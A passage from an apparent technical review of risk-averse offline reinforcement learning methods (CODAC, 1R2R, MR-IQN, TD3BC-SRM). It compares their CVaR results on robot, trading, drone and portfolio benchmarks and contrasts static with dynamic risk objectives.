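| Half-Cheetah expert | −207 ± 47 | 100 ± 71 | 123 ± 90 | 151 ± 133 |
| Hopper medium | 693 ± 161 | 768 ± 101 | 953 ± 29 | 976 ± 272 |
| Hopper mixed | −21 ± 63 | 525 ± 323 | 1,458 ± 21 | 1,450 ± 101 |
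| Hopper expert | 886 ± 133 | 767 ± 373 | 1,024 ± 46 | 986 ± 100 |
| Walker2D medium | 1,344 ± 248 | 663 ± 350 | 1,159 ± 357 | 902 ± 492 |
| Walker2D mixed | −64 ± 78 | −70 ± 76 | 106 ± 147 | 261 ± 231 |
| Walker2D expert | 1,868 ± 55 | 109 ± 73 | 2,035 ± 40 | 1,889 ± 29 |

The CVaR version of CODAC scored higher than the version trained for the mean on five of the nine datasets, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Half-Cheetah mixed, its lead is about two standard errors. The clearest difference is on Walker2D expert, where the mean version scored higher.

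On Hopper mixed, both versions of CODAC scored more than 900 points above O-RAAC. Risk aversion can't explain that advantage, since O-RAAC trained for CVaR and one of the CODAC versions did not. On Walker2D medium, risk-neutral CQL had the best CVaR, but its lead of 442 points over the CVaR version of CODAC is less than two standard errors.

Ma and colleagues blame noisy CVaR estimates, as with O-RAAC, but also suggest that the mean and CVaR are closely correlated on these datasets. The robots' behaviour somewhat supports the second explanation. On Half-Cheetah mixed, where the CVaR objective seems to help, the robot trained for CVaR broke the speed limit on 11% of steps, compared with 54% for the one trained for the mean. On Walker2D mixed, the robot trained for CVaR exceeded the tilt limit more often, at 15% compared with 9%. These figures come from one trained agent per method, over ten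 episodes.

The CVaR scores are based on very little data. Each trained policy ran for only ten test episodes, so its score is the return of its worst episode. This makes the scores slightly optimistic. For normally distributed returns, the worst of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR is 1.75 below.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* reran CODAC on a newer version of the datasets and averaged the worst two of 20 episodes at ten points late in training, across five runs. CODAC did substantially worse than the paper's own method.

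Later comparisons can also mix results from CODAC's two versions. *Diffusion Policies for Risk-Averse Behavior Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists CODAC's CVaR on the medium datasets as −41 for Half-Cheetah, 1,159 for Walker2D and 976 for Hopper. The first two match the original CODAC paper's scores for the version trained for the mean, and the third matches its score for the version trained for CVaR. The 2024 paper also lists standard deviations of 57 for Walker2D and 30 for Hopper, where the original paper has 357 and 272.

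### Conservatism or risk aversion?

CODAC's distributional critic was not enough without the penalty on unfamiliar actions. Ma and colleagues removed that penalty and trained CODAC to maximise the mean return on ordinary D4RL tasks, which have no random penalties. On combined medium and expert data, the normalised return fell from 94 to 12 on Half-Cheetah, from 112 to 26 on Hopper and from 111 to 6 on Walker2D.

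But CQL is conservative too, and its CVaR on Hopper mixed was −21, compared with 1,458 for CODAC trained to maximise the mean return. Ma and colleagues suspect that learning the whole distribution of returns makes training more stable. Tuning may also explain part of the gap, because they chose CODAC's penalty settings by running policies in the simulator but left CQL at the defaults from the original, unpenalised tasks.

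The value of the CVaR objective probably depends on who collected the data. If careful drivers produced most of the van's records, conservatism draws the policy towards the slow road even without CVaR. If 90% of the records come from the fast road, a van trained for the mean stays on the fast road, while one trained for CVaR switches to the slow road. With the same penalty strength as before, the penalty lowers the slow road's CVaR from 60 to 15 at worst, which is still far above the fast road's CVaR of about −150. PointMass resembles the second case because its data come from an agent that ignored the risk.

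### A test on scheduling

van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, compared the two kinds of penalty more directly. Their algorithm assigns factory operations to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. It has a quantile critic but applies CQL's penalty only to the mean. They replaced this with CODAC's penalty on the whole distribution and kept the rest of the algorithm the same.

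They tried seven strengths of CODAC's penalty, with four training runs each, and measured how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones. On new problems like those in training, choosing the top-rated action each time gave schedules that were 11.19% longer with the penalty on the mean and 11.35% longer with CODAC's penalty at its best strength, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.56 percentage points. Averaged over four such measures, the excess was larger with CODAC's penalty than with the penalty on the mean, by a relative 1.59% at CODAC's best strength and 23.59% at its strongest.

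So penalising the whole distribution did not help, but this test could hardly have shown a large benefit. Removing CQL's penalty increased the excess by only about 2.5% on average. In about 90% of states, the action with the highest mean also had the highest 95% quantile, which left little room for the two penalties to lead to different choices of action.

The objective was also risk-neutral. van Remmerden and colleagues limit their conclusion to maximising the mean and say that risk-sensitive scheduling may benefit from CODAC's penalty. Settling the question for CVaR would require training the same algorithm on that objective with each penalty, using data where the common actions are not already the safe ones.

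## Treating ignorance of the environment as risk

O-RAAC and CODAC use one mechanism to keep the policy away from unfamiliar actions and another to avoid risky outcomes. 1R2R, the algorithm introduced by *One Risk to Rule Them All*, uses a single risk measure for both. It learns several models of the environment and trains the policy on simulated transitions biased towards bad outcomes. In regions with little data, the models' predictions tend to differ, so some simulated outcomes are bad and the policy learns to avoid those regions. This works on many datasets, but it gives no protection when all the models make the same mistake.

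### Practising in learned models

An environment model is a neural network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. An agent can practise in the model without acting in the real environment, but its policy tends to exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a van can take a sharp bend at full speed, the policy will learn to drive it that way.

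1R2R trains seven networks on the dataset and keeps the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network predicts a normal distribution, and the algorithm averages the five into one mixture:

$$\bar T(s'|s,a)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}T_i(s'|s,a)$$

The spread of this mixture reflects both the randomness that each network predicts and the disagreement between networks. Training repeats these steps:

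1. Pick a state from the dataset and let the current policy choose an action.
2. Draw ten candidate next states from the mixture.
3. Rank the candidates by the critic's estimate of their value.
4. Shift the probabilities towards the worst candidates. For CVaR at level 0.5, the worst five get a probability of one fifth each and the others get zero.
5. Draw one candidate with these new probabilities and store the transition. Continue from that state until the imagined run is one or five steps long, depending on the setting.
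6. Update the policy and critic with SAC, using batches that are half real and half imagined.

The fourth step applies the adversary from CVaR's dual form to one transition at a time. An ordinary critic that estimates expected returns is enough, because the imagined data are already pessimistic.

### Why one measure covers both dangers

Suppose the van has two models and a risk level of 0.5, and can choose between three roads:

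- The records contain almost no trips on the shortcut. One model predicts next states worth about 100 and the other predicts states worth about 20.
- The icy road has plenty of data. Both models predict the same normal distribution of values, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 50.
- The main road also has plenty of data, and both models predict values close to 55.

On average, five of the ten candidates for the shortcut come from each model, so their mean value is 60. The worst five all come from the pessimistic model, so 1R2R scores the shortcut at 20. The worst half of outcomes averages about 20 on the icy road and about 53 on the main road. A risk-neutral agent would choose the shortcut or the icy road, but 1R2R chooses the main road.

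Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that the mixture's probability of a bad state combines the belief in each model with the probability that model assigns to the state. Raising the combined probability therefore guards against both bad luck and the possibility that a pessimistic model is right, so the algorithm does not need to identify why a candidate is bad.

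For normal distributions, *One Risk to Rule Them All* gives an exact formula. Let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation due to chance and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation due to disagreement. If the state is a single number and the value changes by $K$ for each unit of it, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=V(\mu_0)-c_\alpha|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average predicted state and $c_\alpha$ depends only on the risk level. It is about 0.8 at level 0.5 and 0.2 at level 0.9.

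The square root reduces the effect of disagreement where the environment is noisy. With $K=1$ and a level of 0.5, a disagreement of 30 lowers the value by 24 if there is no randomness, but by only another 3.5 if chance already adds a standard deviation of 100. A lack of data may therefore hardly change 1R2R's value estimates in a very random region.

### Results without randomness

The ordinary D4RL robot tasks are deterministic, so they test whether risk aversion can keep a policy near the data. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Over 12 datasets, 1R2R averaged 67.8, slightly below the 68.9 of RAMBO, a risk-neutral algorithm that also uses learned models. CODAC averaged 61.3 and O-RAAC 24.5.

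When the researchers stopped shifting the probabilities, training diverged on three of the 12 datasets, and the score on Hopper medium-replay fell from 92.9 to 55.3. But the score hardly changed on three of the four Half-Cheetah datasets. A single model also did worse than the ensemble on the datasets that mix medium and expert behaviour, scoring 45.8 instead of 81.6 on Hopper and 58.2 instead of 90.9 on Walker2D.

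A little pessimism was enough. On nine datasets, the best setting was a CVaR level of 0.9, which removes only the best of the ten candidates.

1R2R has two safeguards against distribution shift besides risk aversion, which the paper describes as sufficient on its own. Its imagined runs are short and start from recorded states, and half of every training batch is real data. In tests on six Walker2D datasets with random wind, training on imagined data alone cut the average CVaR score from 28.5 to 7.2. Park and Lee (2025), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, likewise found that training the critic on recorded data was crucial. Their later method gets its pessimism from a lower expectile of imagined returns, a kind of average that gives shortfalls more weight. So although 1R2R needs no explicit penalty for leaving the data, it still needs real data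 to correct its models.

### Results with randomness

The table below shows CVaR at level 0.1 and the mean return on the currency-exchange and HIV-treatment tasks, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Currency, CVaR | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
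| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

Risk aversion doubled the CVaR on the currency task, while the ensemble made little difference. A policy that traded at random collected the data, so the data probably covered most situations, leaving chance as the main source of risk. CODAC had a slightly higher CVaR on this task but a lower mean.

On the HIV task, risk-neutral RAMBO came within 1.4 points of 1R2R's CVaR. Without risk aversion, some of 1R2R's training runs became unstable, which lowered its mean return as well as its CVaR. Risk aversion may therefore have helped on this task mostly by stabilizing training.

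In the largest set of tests, random gusts of wind pushed the Hopper and Walker2D robots. Each CVaR score below is an average over four datasets, from two robots and two wind strengths.

| Data | 1R2R | CODAC | O-RAAC | RAMBO | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 31.2 | 32.4 | 13.2 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Medium-replay | 42.9 | 34.4 | 7.0 | 36.2 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Medium and expert | 36.6 | 36.5 | 10.7 | 25.6 | 58.9 | 58.5 |

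The medium-replay datasets contain everything an agent did while learning, and 1R2R was clearly the best method on them. Its advantage over CODAC comes almost entirely from these datasets. The paper also ranks 1R2R first on the medium data, but CQL and TD3+BC have higher averages there because 1R2R scored only 19.4 on Walker2D in strong wind, compared with 43.1 for CQL and 48.2 for TD3+BC.

On the combined medium and expert data, CQL and TD3+BC won by more than 20 points, although neither has a risk-averse objective. The paper notes that methods with learned models often struggle on data that mix behaviours. If the recorded behaviour is good, staying close to it may avoid the worst outcomes better than training in an imperfect model.

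### A risk level that is hard to interpret

1R2R shifts the probabilities at every step, so its objective is dynamic risk. Even at a level of 0.9, the adversary can multiply the probability of a bad transition by 1/0.9 at each step. Over 100 steps, these factors compound and can make an episode about 38,000 times as likely. 1R2R does not shift the real data that makes up half of each batch, so in practice the policy optimises something between this objective and the mean.

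When risk is controlled at each step, the policy has to avoid uncertainty throughout the episode, so it has little opportunity to drift away from the data. Controlling the risk of the whole episode would probably require simulating whole episodes, and model errors accumulate over long runs.

However, a user who cares about the worst tenth of episodes cannot tell which level to choose. On the currency task, Rigter found that lowering the level from 0.9 to 0.7 and then 0.5 produced fewer bad outcomes and a lower average. But the researchers chose the level and the length of the imagined runs for each dataset by running the trained policies in the simulator. As with O-RAAC, someone who has only records cannot do this.

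### When the models agree but are wrong

1R2R detects missing data only when its models disagree. If the van's records contain twenty trips on the fast road and no crash, all five models may predict a safe trip. The imagined data then contain no crashes, and lowering the risk level doesn't help. Adding models may not help either. On the windy Walker2D datasets, keeping 15 of 20 models instead of five of seven lowered the average CVaR from 28.5 to 23.6. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a related shortcut, taking the lowest estimate in an ensemble, can misrepresent uncertainty where data are limited.

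The normal distributions can understate risk even when the records contain crashes. At level 0.05 the fast road's true CVaR is −400, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives about −150. Rigter acknowledges that this version of 1R2R is unsuitable for sudden jumps such as the random penalties in O-RAAC's tests.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik et al., 2026) measures ignorance by the amount of relevant evidence. Its method is mainly for classification, where a model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of outcomes. The method weights each training example by its similarity to the new case, then keeps every probability distribution that explains the weighted examples almost as well as the best one does. These distributions form a credal set, and the final decision guards against the worst distribution in it.

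If all twenty of the van's trips are fully relevant, the crash-free record is $(1-p)^{20}$ times as likely under a crash probability of $p$ as under a probability of zero. If the method keeps every $p$ for which this ratio is at least 0.05, it allows crash probabilities of up to 14%. After 100 trips without a crash, the limit would be about 3%. So the method can remain cautious even when the records contain no crash and all the models' predictions agree. However, someone must first list a crash as a possible outcome and specify how bad it would be.

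### Separate settings for chance and ignorance

Even with perfect estimates, a user may want to avoid one kind of uncertainty more than the other. A company with thousands of vans can absorb the random delays of an icy road because they average out. But if its model of the shortcut is wrong, the error affects every van that takes it. A hospital might instead accept some ignorance about a promising drug but avoid treatments whose effects vary widely. 1R2R has no setting for either preference.

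Composite risk uses two risk measures. The first scores the outcomes within each model, and the second combines the scores of the different models. Using the mean at either stage makes the agent neutral to the uncertainty at that stage. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) introduced composite risk in *SENTINEL* for agents that are still collecting data. *One Risk to Rule Them All* proposes it as future work, partly because an algorithm may estimate one of the two kinds of uncertainty less accurately than the other.

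With a standard deviation of 3 for each model's predictions on the shortcut and the main road, the earlier example gives these scores:

| Treatment | Shortcut | Icy road | Main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to both | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| One measure for both, level 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 53 |
| Averse to ignorance only, level 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 55 |
| Averse to chance only, level 0.5 | 58 | 20 | 53 |

The company with many vans could take the icy road, while someone worried only about chance would take the shortcut. The method of Löhr and colleagues also has separate settings for the size of the credal set and the CVaR level. They report that it avoided catastrophic decisions in their tests with little loss of average performance.

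Controlling the two kinds of uncertainty separately requires a separate estimate of each, and these estimates may be unreliable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Smith et al., 2024) argues that dividing uncertainty into only two kinds is too crude to describe all the quantities researchers care about. A later version of the paper adds that a common measure of how much uncertainty more data would remove can be highly inaccurate. If the estimates are poor, having a setting for each kind of uncertainty might give a false sense of control. 1R2R has the advantage of avoiding this division by using a single risk measure.

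Ni, Derman and Jain (2025), in *Long-horizon Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, question whether an agent should always avoid what it does not know. They train the agent to maximise average reward across plausible models and let it use what it has observed since deployment. A van trained this way might start down the shortcut and turn back at the first sign that the pessimistic model is right. 1R2R cannot plan to learn like this because it keeps its beliefs fixed. But exploring is sensible only if the first sign of trouble comes before the disaster. The average-reward objective also does not limit tail risk.

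### Model risk: distrusting the predicted returns

An algorithm can also allow for ignorance without learning models of the environment. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, borrow the idea of model risk from finance, where it means the worst risk across plausible alternatives to a model. The "model" in their algorithm, MR-IQN, is the critic's predicted return distribution $Z$. If higher scores are better, the model-risk score is

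$$\min_X\ \mathrm{SRM}_\phi(X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[X]=\mu,\ \ \mathrm{sd}(X)=\sigma,\ \ W_2(X,Z)<\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The alternatives $X$ must have a given mean and standard deviation and lie within a certain Wasserstein distance of the prediction. The measure $\mathrm{SRM}_\phi$ can be any spectral risk measure.

MR-IQN trains several distributional critics, five in the main experiments, and sets the limits from their predictions:

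1. It takes the lowest predicted mean as $\mu$ and the highest predicted standard deviation as $\sigma$.
2. It pools the critics' quantiles into one distribution and measures how far each critic is from it. The largest squared distance is $\varepsilon$, so more disagreement allows worse alternatives.
3. It takes the critic with the worst risk score as $Z$ and calculates the model-risk score from a formula.

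If $\varepsilon$ is large, the distance limit no longer matters, and for CVaR the score is

$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha}-1}$$

Suppose one critic predicts a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and another predicts one with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 30. MR-IQN uses the second critic, whose CVaR at level 0.1 is about 27. The worst distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of −10, so the score lies between −10 and 27. The range at level 0.5 is only 50 to 56, because the shape of the distribution matters less.

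The published formula for smaller values of $\varepsilon$ has a plus sign where a minus sign seems to belong. As printed, it can give a score above the mean, which is impossible for a spectral measure.

1R2R responds to differences among its networks' predictions of the next state, and its adversary chooses from those predicted states. MR-IQN instead uses differences among critics' predictions of the return, and its worst case can include returns that no critic predicted. It applies its risk measure to the whole predicted return at once, while 1R2R applies its measure again at every imagined transition. MR-IQN also explicitly penalizes actions that differ from those in the data, which 1R2R does not.

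MR-IQN treats chance and ignorance separately. The user controls only the allowance for chance, through the risk measure, because the critics' disagreement sets the allowance for ignorance automatically. This saves tuning, but MR-IQN fails in the same situation as 1R2R. If every critic learns from twenty crash-free trips that the fast road always returns 100, then $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ are both zero and the model-risk score is 100.

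### The finance and drone experiments

Yoo and Woo report that MR-IQN reduces risk by 11.2% to 18.5% compared with the best competing method, IQN-TD3+BC. That method is MR-IQN without the model-risk calculation, so the comparison isolates the calculation's effect well. They tested both methods in simulated markets built from price data for February to December 2023, with a leverage of 100 for currencies and 10 for stocks.

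| Task and measure | IQN-TD3+BC | MR-IQN |
|---|---|---|
| Currency, CVaR at 0.5 | 454 ± 12 | 557 ± 173 |
| Currency, Wang measure | 1,308 ± 90 | 1,640 ± 58 |
| Stocks, CVaR at 0.5 | 30.9 ± 1.2 | 31.2 ± 1.0 |
| Stocks, Wang measure | 55.6 ± 1.8 | 58.6 ± 1.6 |

The 18.5% is how far 454 falls below 557. Both numbers are average profits in the worst half of episodes, so the percentage doesn't measure the probability or size of a loss. The corresponding figure for the Wang measure is 20.3%, and no pair of scores in the main comparisons gives 11.2%.

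If the ± values are standard deviations over the five runs, the difference behind the 18.5% is only about 1.3 standard errors, while the Wang result is much clearer at about seven. The benefit on stocks is also clear deeper in the tail. When both methods trained for CVaR at level 0.1, MR-IQN scored 10.4 and IQN-TD3+BC scored 8.7, a difference of more than five standard errors.

The currency profits are large enough to warrant caution. The reward is the profit relative to the starting balance, and a score near −100 seems to mean losing all of it. On that scale, MR-IQN made more than five times its starting balance even in the worst half of episodes. Yoo and Woo give a single date range for their data and describe no separate test period, so the results provide little evidence about trading in a future market.

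MR-IQN also discards its critics' highest quantiles, a technique from an earlier algorithm called TQC. Doing this without any model-risk calculation raised the currency CVaR from 154 to 476. Much of MR-IQN's lead over CODAC, which scored 250, may therefore have nothing to do with model risk.

The self-driving experiment used a simulated quadcopter drone, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while random wind disturbed its flight. With CVaR at level 0.5, MR-IQN collided in 11.6% of episodes and IQN-TD3+BC in 14.8%. With the Wang measure, the rates were 10.6% and 14.4%. Both differences favour MR-IQN, but they are only about one to two standard errors.

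CODAC and O-RAAC did much worse, with CVaR scores of −426 and −88. Neither learned to fly as safely as the policy that collected the data, which scored 79, so beating them on this task is weak evidence for MR-IQN.

Yoo and Woo did not run 1R2R on the market or drone tasks, because it needs a rule for telling from the state whether an episode has ended. They compared it with MR-IQN only on the deterministic D4RL tasks, using the published 1R2R scores. MR-IQN averaged 68.6 and 1R2R averaged 67.8. 1R2R scored higher on every Half-Cheetah dataset, while MR-IQN scored higher on the combined medium and expert data for Hopper and Walker2D, where 1R2R had been relatively weak. These scores are mean returns, so they don't show which method protects better against rare disasters.

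## Optimising the risk of the whole episode

O-RAAC and CODAC choose each action by the risk of the return still to come, and 1R2R applies its risk measure again at every step. Their experiments, however, measure the CVaR of whole episodes, which is a static risk. An agent that avoids risk at every step can do worse on that measure than one that sometimes accepts risk. Moghimi and Ku therefore built offline algorithms that optimise static risk directly. These mostly beat O-RAAC and CODAC, but a similar algorithm that ignores risk did too.

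### A gamble after a bad start

Suppose an agent banks 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. It may then take a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.9 and costs 50 with probability 0.1. The gamble is worth 13 on average, but its CVaR at level 0.1 is −50, so a step-wise agent at that level always refuses it. The table compares the possible policies:

| Policy | Static CVaR, level 0.1 | Dynamic CVaR, level 0.1 | Mean |
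|---|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gamble only after a bad start | 13 | −50 | 91.3 |
| Gamble only after a good start | 0 | 0 | 101.7 |
| Always gamble | 13 | −50 | 103 |

If the agent never gambles, the worst tenth of episodes all return 0. If it gambles only after a bad start, the worst tenth consists of the episodes with a bad start, and the CVaR is the average over their wins and losses, which is 13. Gambling after a good start doesn't affect the static CVaR, because even a loss there leaves the agent with 50. The step-wise agent's caution gives it the lowest mean in the table without improving its worst tenth.

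Before the episode, the plan to gamble after a bad start scores 13 and the plan to refuse scores 0. Recalculated after the bad start, gambling scores −50 and refusing scores 0, although the gamble hasn't changed. This reversal is called time inconsistency, and Rigter considers it the main drawback of static risk in sequential problems. An agent can achieve the score of 13 only if it sticks to its original plan.

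Refusing is at least optimal for dynamic risk here, but *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that the usual step-wise rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither kind of risk. To see how, suppose the example also includes an unavoidable 10% chance of losing 50 just before the gamble, and the agent can pay 20 at the outset to skip the whole episode.

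The step-wise agent plays because the episode has a CVaR of −5 if it later refuses the gamble, which it does. An agent optimising static risk would play, then gamble after a bad start, which gives a CVaR of 8. An agent optimising dynamic risk would pay the 20, because playing scores −50 by that measure. Lim and Malik propose a different update rule for distributional critics to correct the problem.

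### Is gambling after bad luck desirable?

The static agent becomes risk-neutral after the bad start because every outcome in that branch already belongs to the worst tenth. That may suit an investor who cares about the average result of bad quarters, but it seems less suitable for a patient whose first treatment has failed. The patient still has to live with the result of the second treatment and doesn't benefit from other patients' good starts.

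*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly argues for dynamic CVaR on the grounds that, in driving and clinical treatment, people strongly prefer policies with a low risk of catastrophe at every stage of the decision. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) likewise describes a trade-off in which static CVaR favours actions that perform better in general, while dynamic CVaR keeps the agent out of catastrophic states.

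Dynamic risk is also time-consistent and has a step-by-step equation that algorithms can solve. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) acknowledges both advantages but focuses on static CVaR, noting that static measures are often easier to interpret. But as in 1R2R, dynamic risk leads to extreme caution, and its risk level is hard to choose. Moghimi and Ku add that the policy gradient for dynamic risk requires a model of the environment.

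Not all static risk measures encourage gambling after bad luck. CVaR encourages it in this example because it gives equal weight to everything in the worst tenth. A spectral measure could instead average the CVaRs at levels 0.1 and 0.01. The worst hundredth of episodes under the gambling plan all return −50, so the plan would score $(13-50)/2=-18.5$, while refusing would score 0. A user who fears the very worst outcomes can therefore choose a steeper spectrum and still optimise the whole episode. Dynamic risk seems the better choice when the danger at each stage has to be low regardless of what happened before.

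### Remembering the reward so far

To optimise static risk, the agent may need to take into account how the episode has gone so far. Suppose the gamble now wins 50 or loses 150, with the same probabilities. The best policy accepts the gamble after a bad start and refuses it after a good one, which gives a CVaR of 30. Always refusing gives 0, and always gambling gives −60. A policy that ignores the start can't do better than 0, even if it gambles at random.

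*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that most existing policy-gradient methods for CVaR nevertheless search only among policies that depend on the current state. Moghimi and Ku instead add two numbers to the state, the discounted reward so far, $s_t$, and the accumulated discount, $c_t$:

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+c_t r_t,\qquad c_{t+1}=\gamma c_t,\qquad s_0=0,\ c_0=1$$

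If the remaining return is $G$, the return of the whole episode is $s_t+c_tG$. Wang and colleagues also extend the state in their static method, adding a budget from which they subtract each reward.

Memory alone is not enough, because the CVaR of an episode is not an average of the CVaRs of its branches. Moghimi and Ku solve this by applying a concave function $h$ to the total return and maximising its mean. For CVaR, the function is

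$$h(z)=q+\frac{1}{\alpha}\min(z-q,\,0)$$

where $q$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the episode's return. This is the OCE formula for CVaR with $b=q$. For a general spectral measure, $h$ is a weighted average of such functions at different levels:

$$h(z)=\int_0^1\left[q_u+\frac{1}{u}\min(z-q_u,\,0)\right]\mu(du)$$

Here $q_u$ is the $u$-quantile, and the weights $\mu$ follow from the spectrum $\phi$. CVaR puts all the weight on $u=\alpha$.

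With $h$ fixed, the objective $\mathbb{E}[h(s+cG)]$ is an ordinary expected value. Its value at one step is the average of its possible values at the next, so an algorithm can work backwards through the episode as in standard reinforcement learning. The agent also has no reason to abandon its plan halfway, because it judges every action by the same function of the total return.

### Updating the risk function and the policy

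The correct $h$ depends on the quantiles of the return, which depend on the policy. The algorithm therefore alternates between two loops:

1. The outer loop takes the distributional critic's prediction for the start of the episode, reads off the quantiles and computes a new $h$.
2. The inner loop keeps $h$ fixed and trains the critic and the actor in the extended state. The actor's objective is $\mathbb{E}[h(s+cG)]/c$, where dividing by $c$ offsets the discount already applied to $G$.

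Moghimi and Ku use 50 quantiles and update $h$ every 500 steps. The critic still predicts the ordinary remaining return, so it can learn from the reward at each step.

In the original gamble, suppose the agent's initial policy is to gamble half the time, so the 0.1-quantile of its return is 20. After a bad start, refusing scores $20+10\times(0-20)=-180$. Gambling scores 20 if it wins and −680 if it loses, an average of −50, so the agent learns to gamble. After a good start, both choices score 20, because every possible return is above the quantile.

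For finite states and actions, Moghimi and Ku prove that the inner loop converges to the best policy for a fixed $h$, given a suitable policy-gradient method and step sizes. They also prove that alternating the loops never lowers the static objective and that its gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero. Both theorems apply to agents that continue to interact with the environment, and the paper has no convergence guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset.

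The theorems also don't guarantee that the alternating loops find the best policy. For example, if the probability of the bad start rises from 0.1 to 0.12 and the agent initially gambles after only 10% of bad starts, the 0.1-quantile is 0, so $h(z)=10\min(z,0)$. Under $h$, gambling after a bad start scores −50 and refusing scores 0, so the agent stops gambling and stays at a CVaR of 0, although always gambling would give 11.6. An agent that starts by gambling half the time finds the better policy. Getting stuck like this could be a particular problem offline, where the algorithm keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour, which may be cautious.

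### Two ways to stay near the data

OAC-SRM, the first offline version, builds on a risk-neutral algorithm called advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC). Its actor imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that the critic rates highly. The update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\bar x,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|\bar x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_h(\bar x,a)}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

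where $\bar x$ is the extended state and the advantage $A_h$ measures how much better the action scores under $h$ than the policy's average action. With $\lambda=1$, a recorded action with an advantage of 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight of an average one. A very large $\lambda$ gives all recorded actions nearly equal weight, which is plain imitation.

The formula comes from maximising the risk-adjusted return under a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy. The derivation uses the states in the dataset in place of those the new policy would visit. This approximation is reasonable only while the new policy remains similar to the behaviour policy. Unlike O-RAAC, OAC-SRM doesn't need a separate model of the behaviour policy.

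TD3BC-SRM builds on TD3+BC, the risk-neutral algorithm from the currency-exchange test, and has a deterministic actor. Each update adjusts the actor's action to raise the critic's risk-adjusted score, while a behaviour-cloning term pulls it towards the recorded action.

The critic predicts quantiles of the remaining return $G$, and the update weights each one by $\phi(F(s+cG))$. Here $s+cG$ is the total return of the episode, and $F$ gives its position in the distribution of total returns predicted at the start. For CVaR at level 0.1, the weight is ten if the total falls in the worst tenth of that distribution and zero otherwise.

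O-RAAC always uses the lowest tenth of the distribution of remaining return, whereas TD3BC-SRM may use every quantile after a bad start and none after a very good one. If it uses none, only the cloning term is left, and the actor imitates the data. Adding some weight on the mean ensures that the critic still influences the actor. Moghimi and Ku call this combination of the mean and CVaR Mean-CVaR, and use it in most of their experiments.

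### Trading a simulated asset

Moghimi and Ku first tested their algorithms on trading an asset whose price fluctuates around a long-run average. The agent pays transaction costs and incurs a penalty for anything it still holds at the end. In the online test, the static method based on TD3 and the step-wise algorithm DSAC had similar CVaR at level 0.2, but the static method had a higher mean.

They report similar trends offline. On data from the whole training run of an expert agent, TD3BC-SRM and CODAC had comparable CVaRs but different means. On data from a random policy, both static algorithms did better than O-RAAC and CODAC.

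The similar CVaRs are a little surprising, since only the static methods directly optimise the CVaR of the episode. Perhaps the step-wise policies were already close to the best possible CVaR on this task, and their extra caution only reduced their profit.

CODAC and TD3BC-SRM also differ in much more than their objectives. Moghimi and Ku ran a more controlled test, using the same TD3-based algorithm with either a static or a step-wise objective, both with an exponential spectrum. The step-wise policies were more conservative and had lower average returns when risk aversion was high. This supports the argument for static risk, but the agents could interact with the environment, and Moghimi and Ku did not repeat the comparison offline.

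### Dividing money between shares, gold and cash

The portfolio experiment used daily prices from 2005 to 2024. At each step the agent divided its money between a fund that tracks large US companies, a gold fund and cash. Each episode lasted 63 trading days, about three months, and each trade cost 0.25% of its value. The first 80% of the price history was used for training and the last 20% for testing. The offline dataset contained everything that a risk-neutral TD3 agent had done while learning to trade.

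These are the test results, with standard deviations over five training runs. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

| Strategy | Mean | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, risk-neutral | 100.0 ± 1.9 | 0.8 ± 2.2 |
| TD3BC-SRM, 40% weight on the mean | 94.3 ± 5.7 | 11.7 ± 15.5 |
| TD3BC-SRM, 20% weight on the mean | 84.5 ± 8.8 | 30.7 ± 15.9 |
| TD3BC-SRM, CVaR only | 87.4 ± 16.5 | 33.2 ± 40.6 |
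| Equal split between the three assets | 89.0 | 40.8 |

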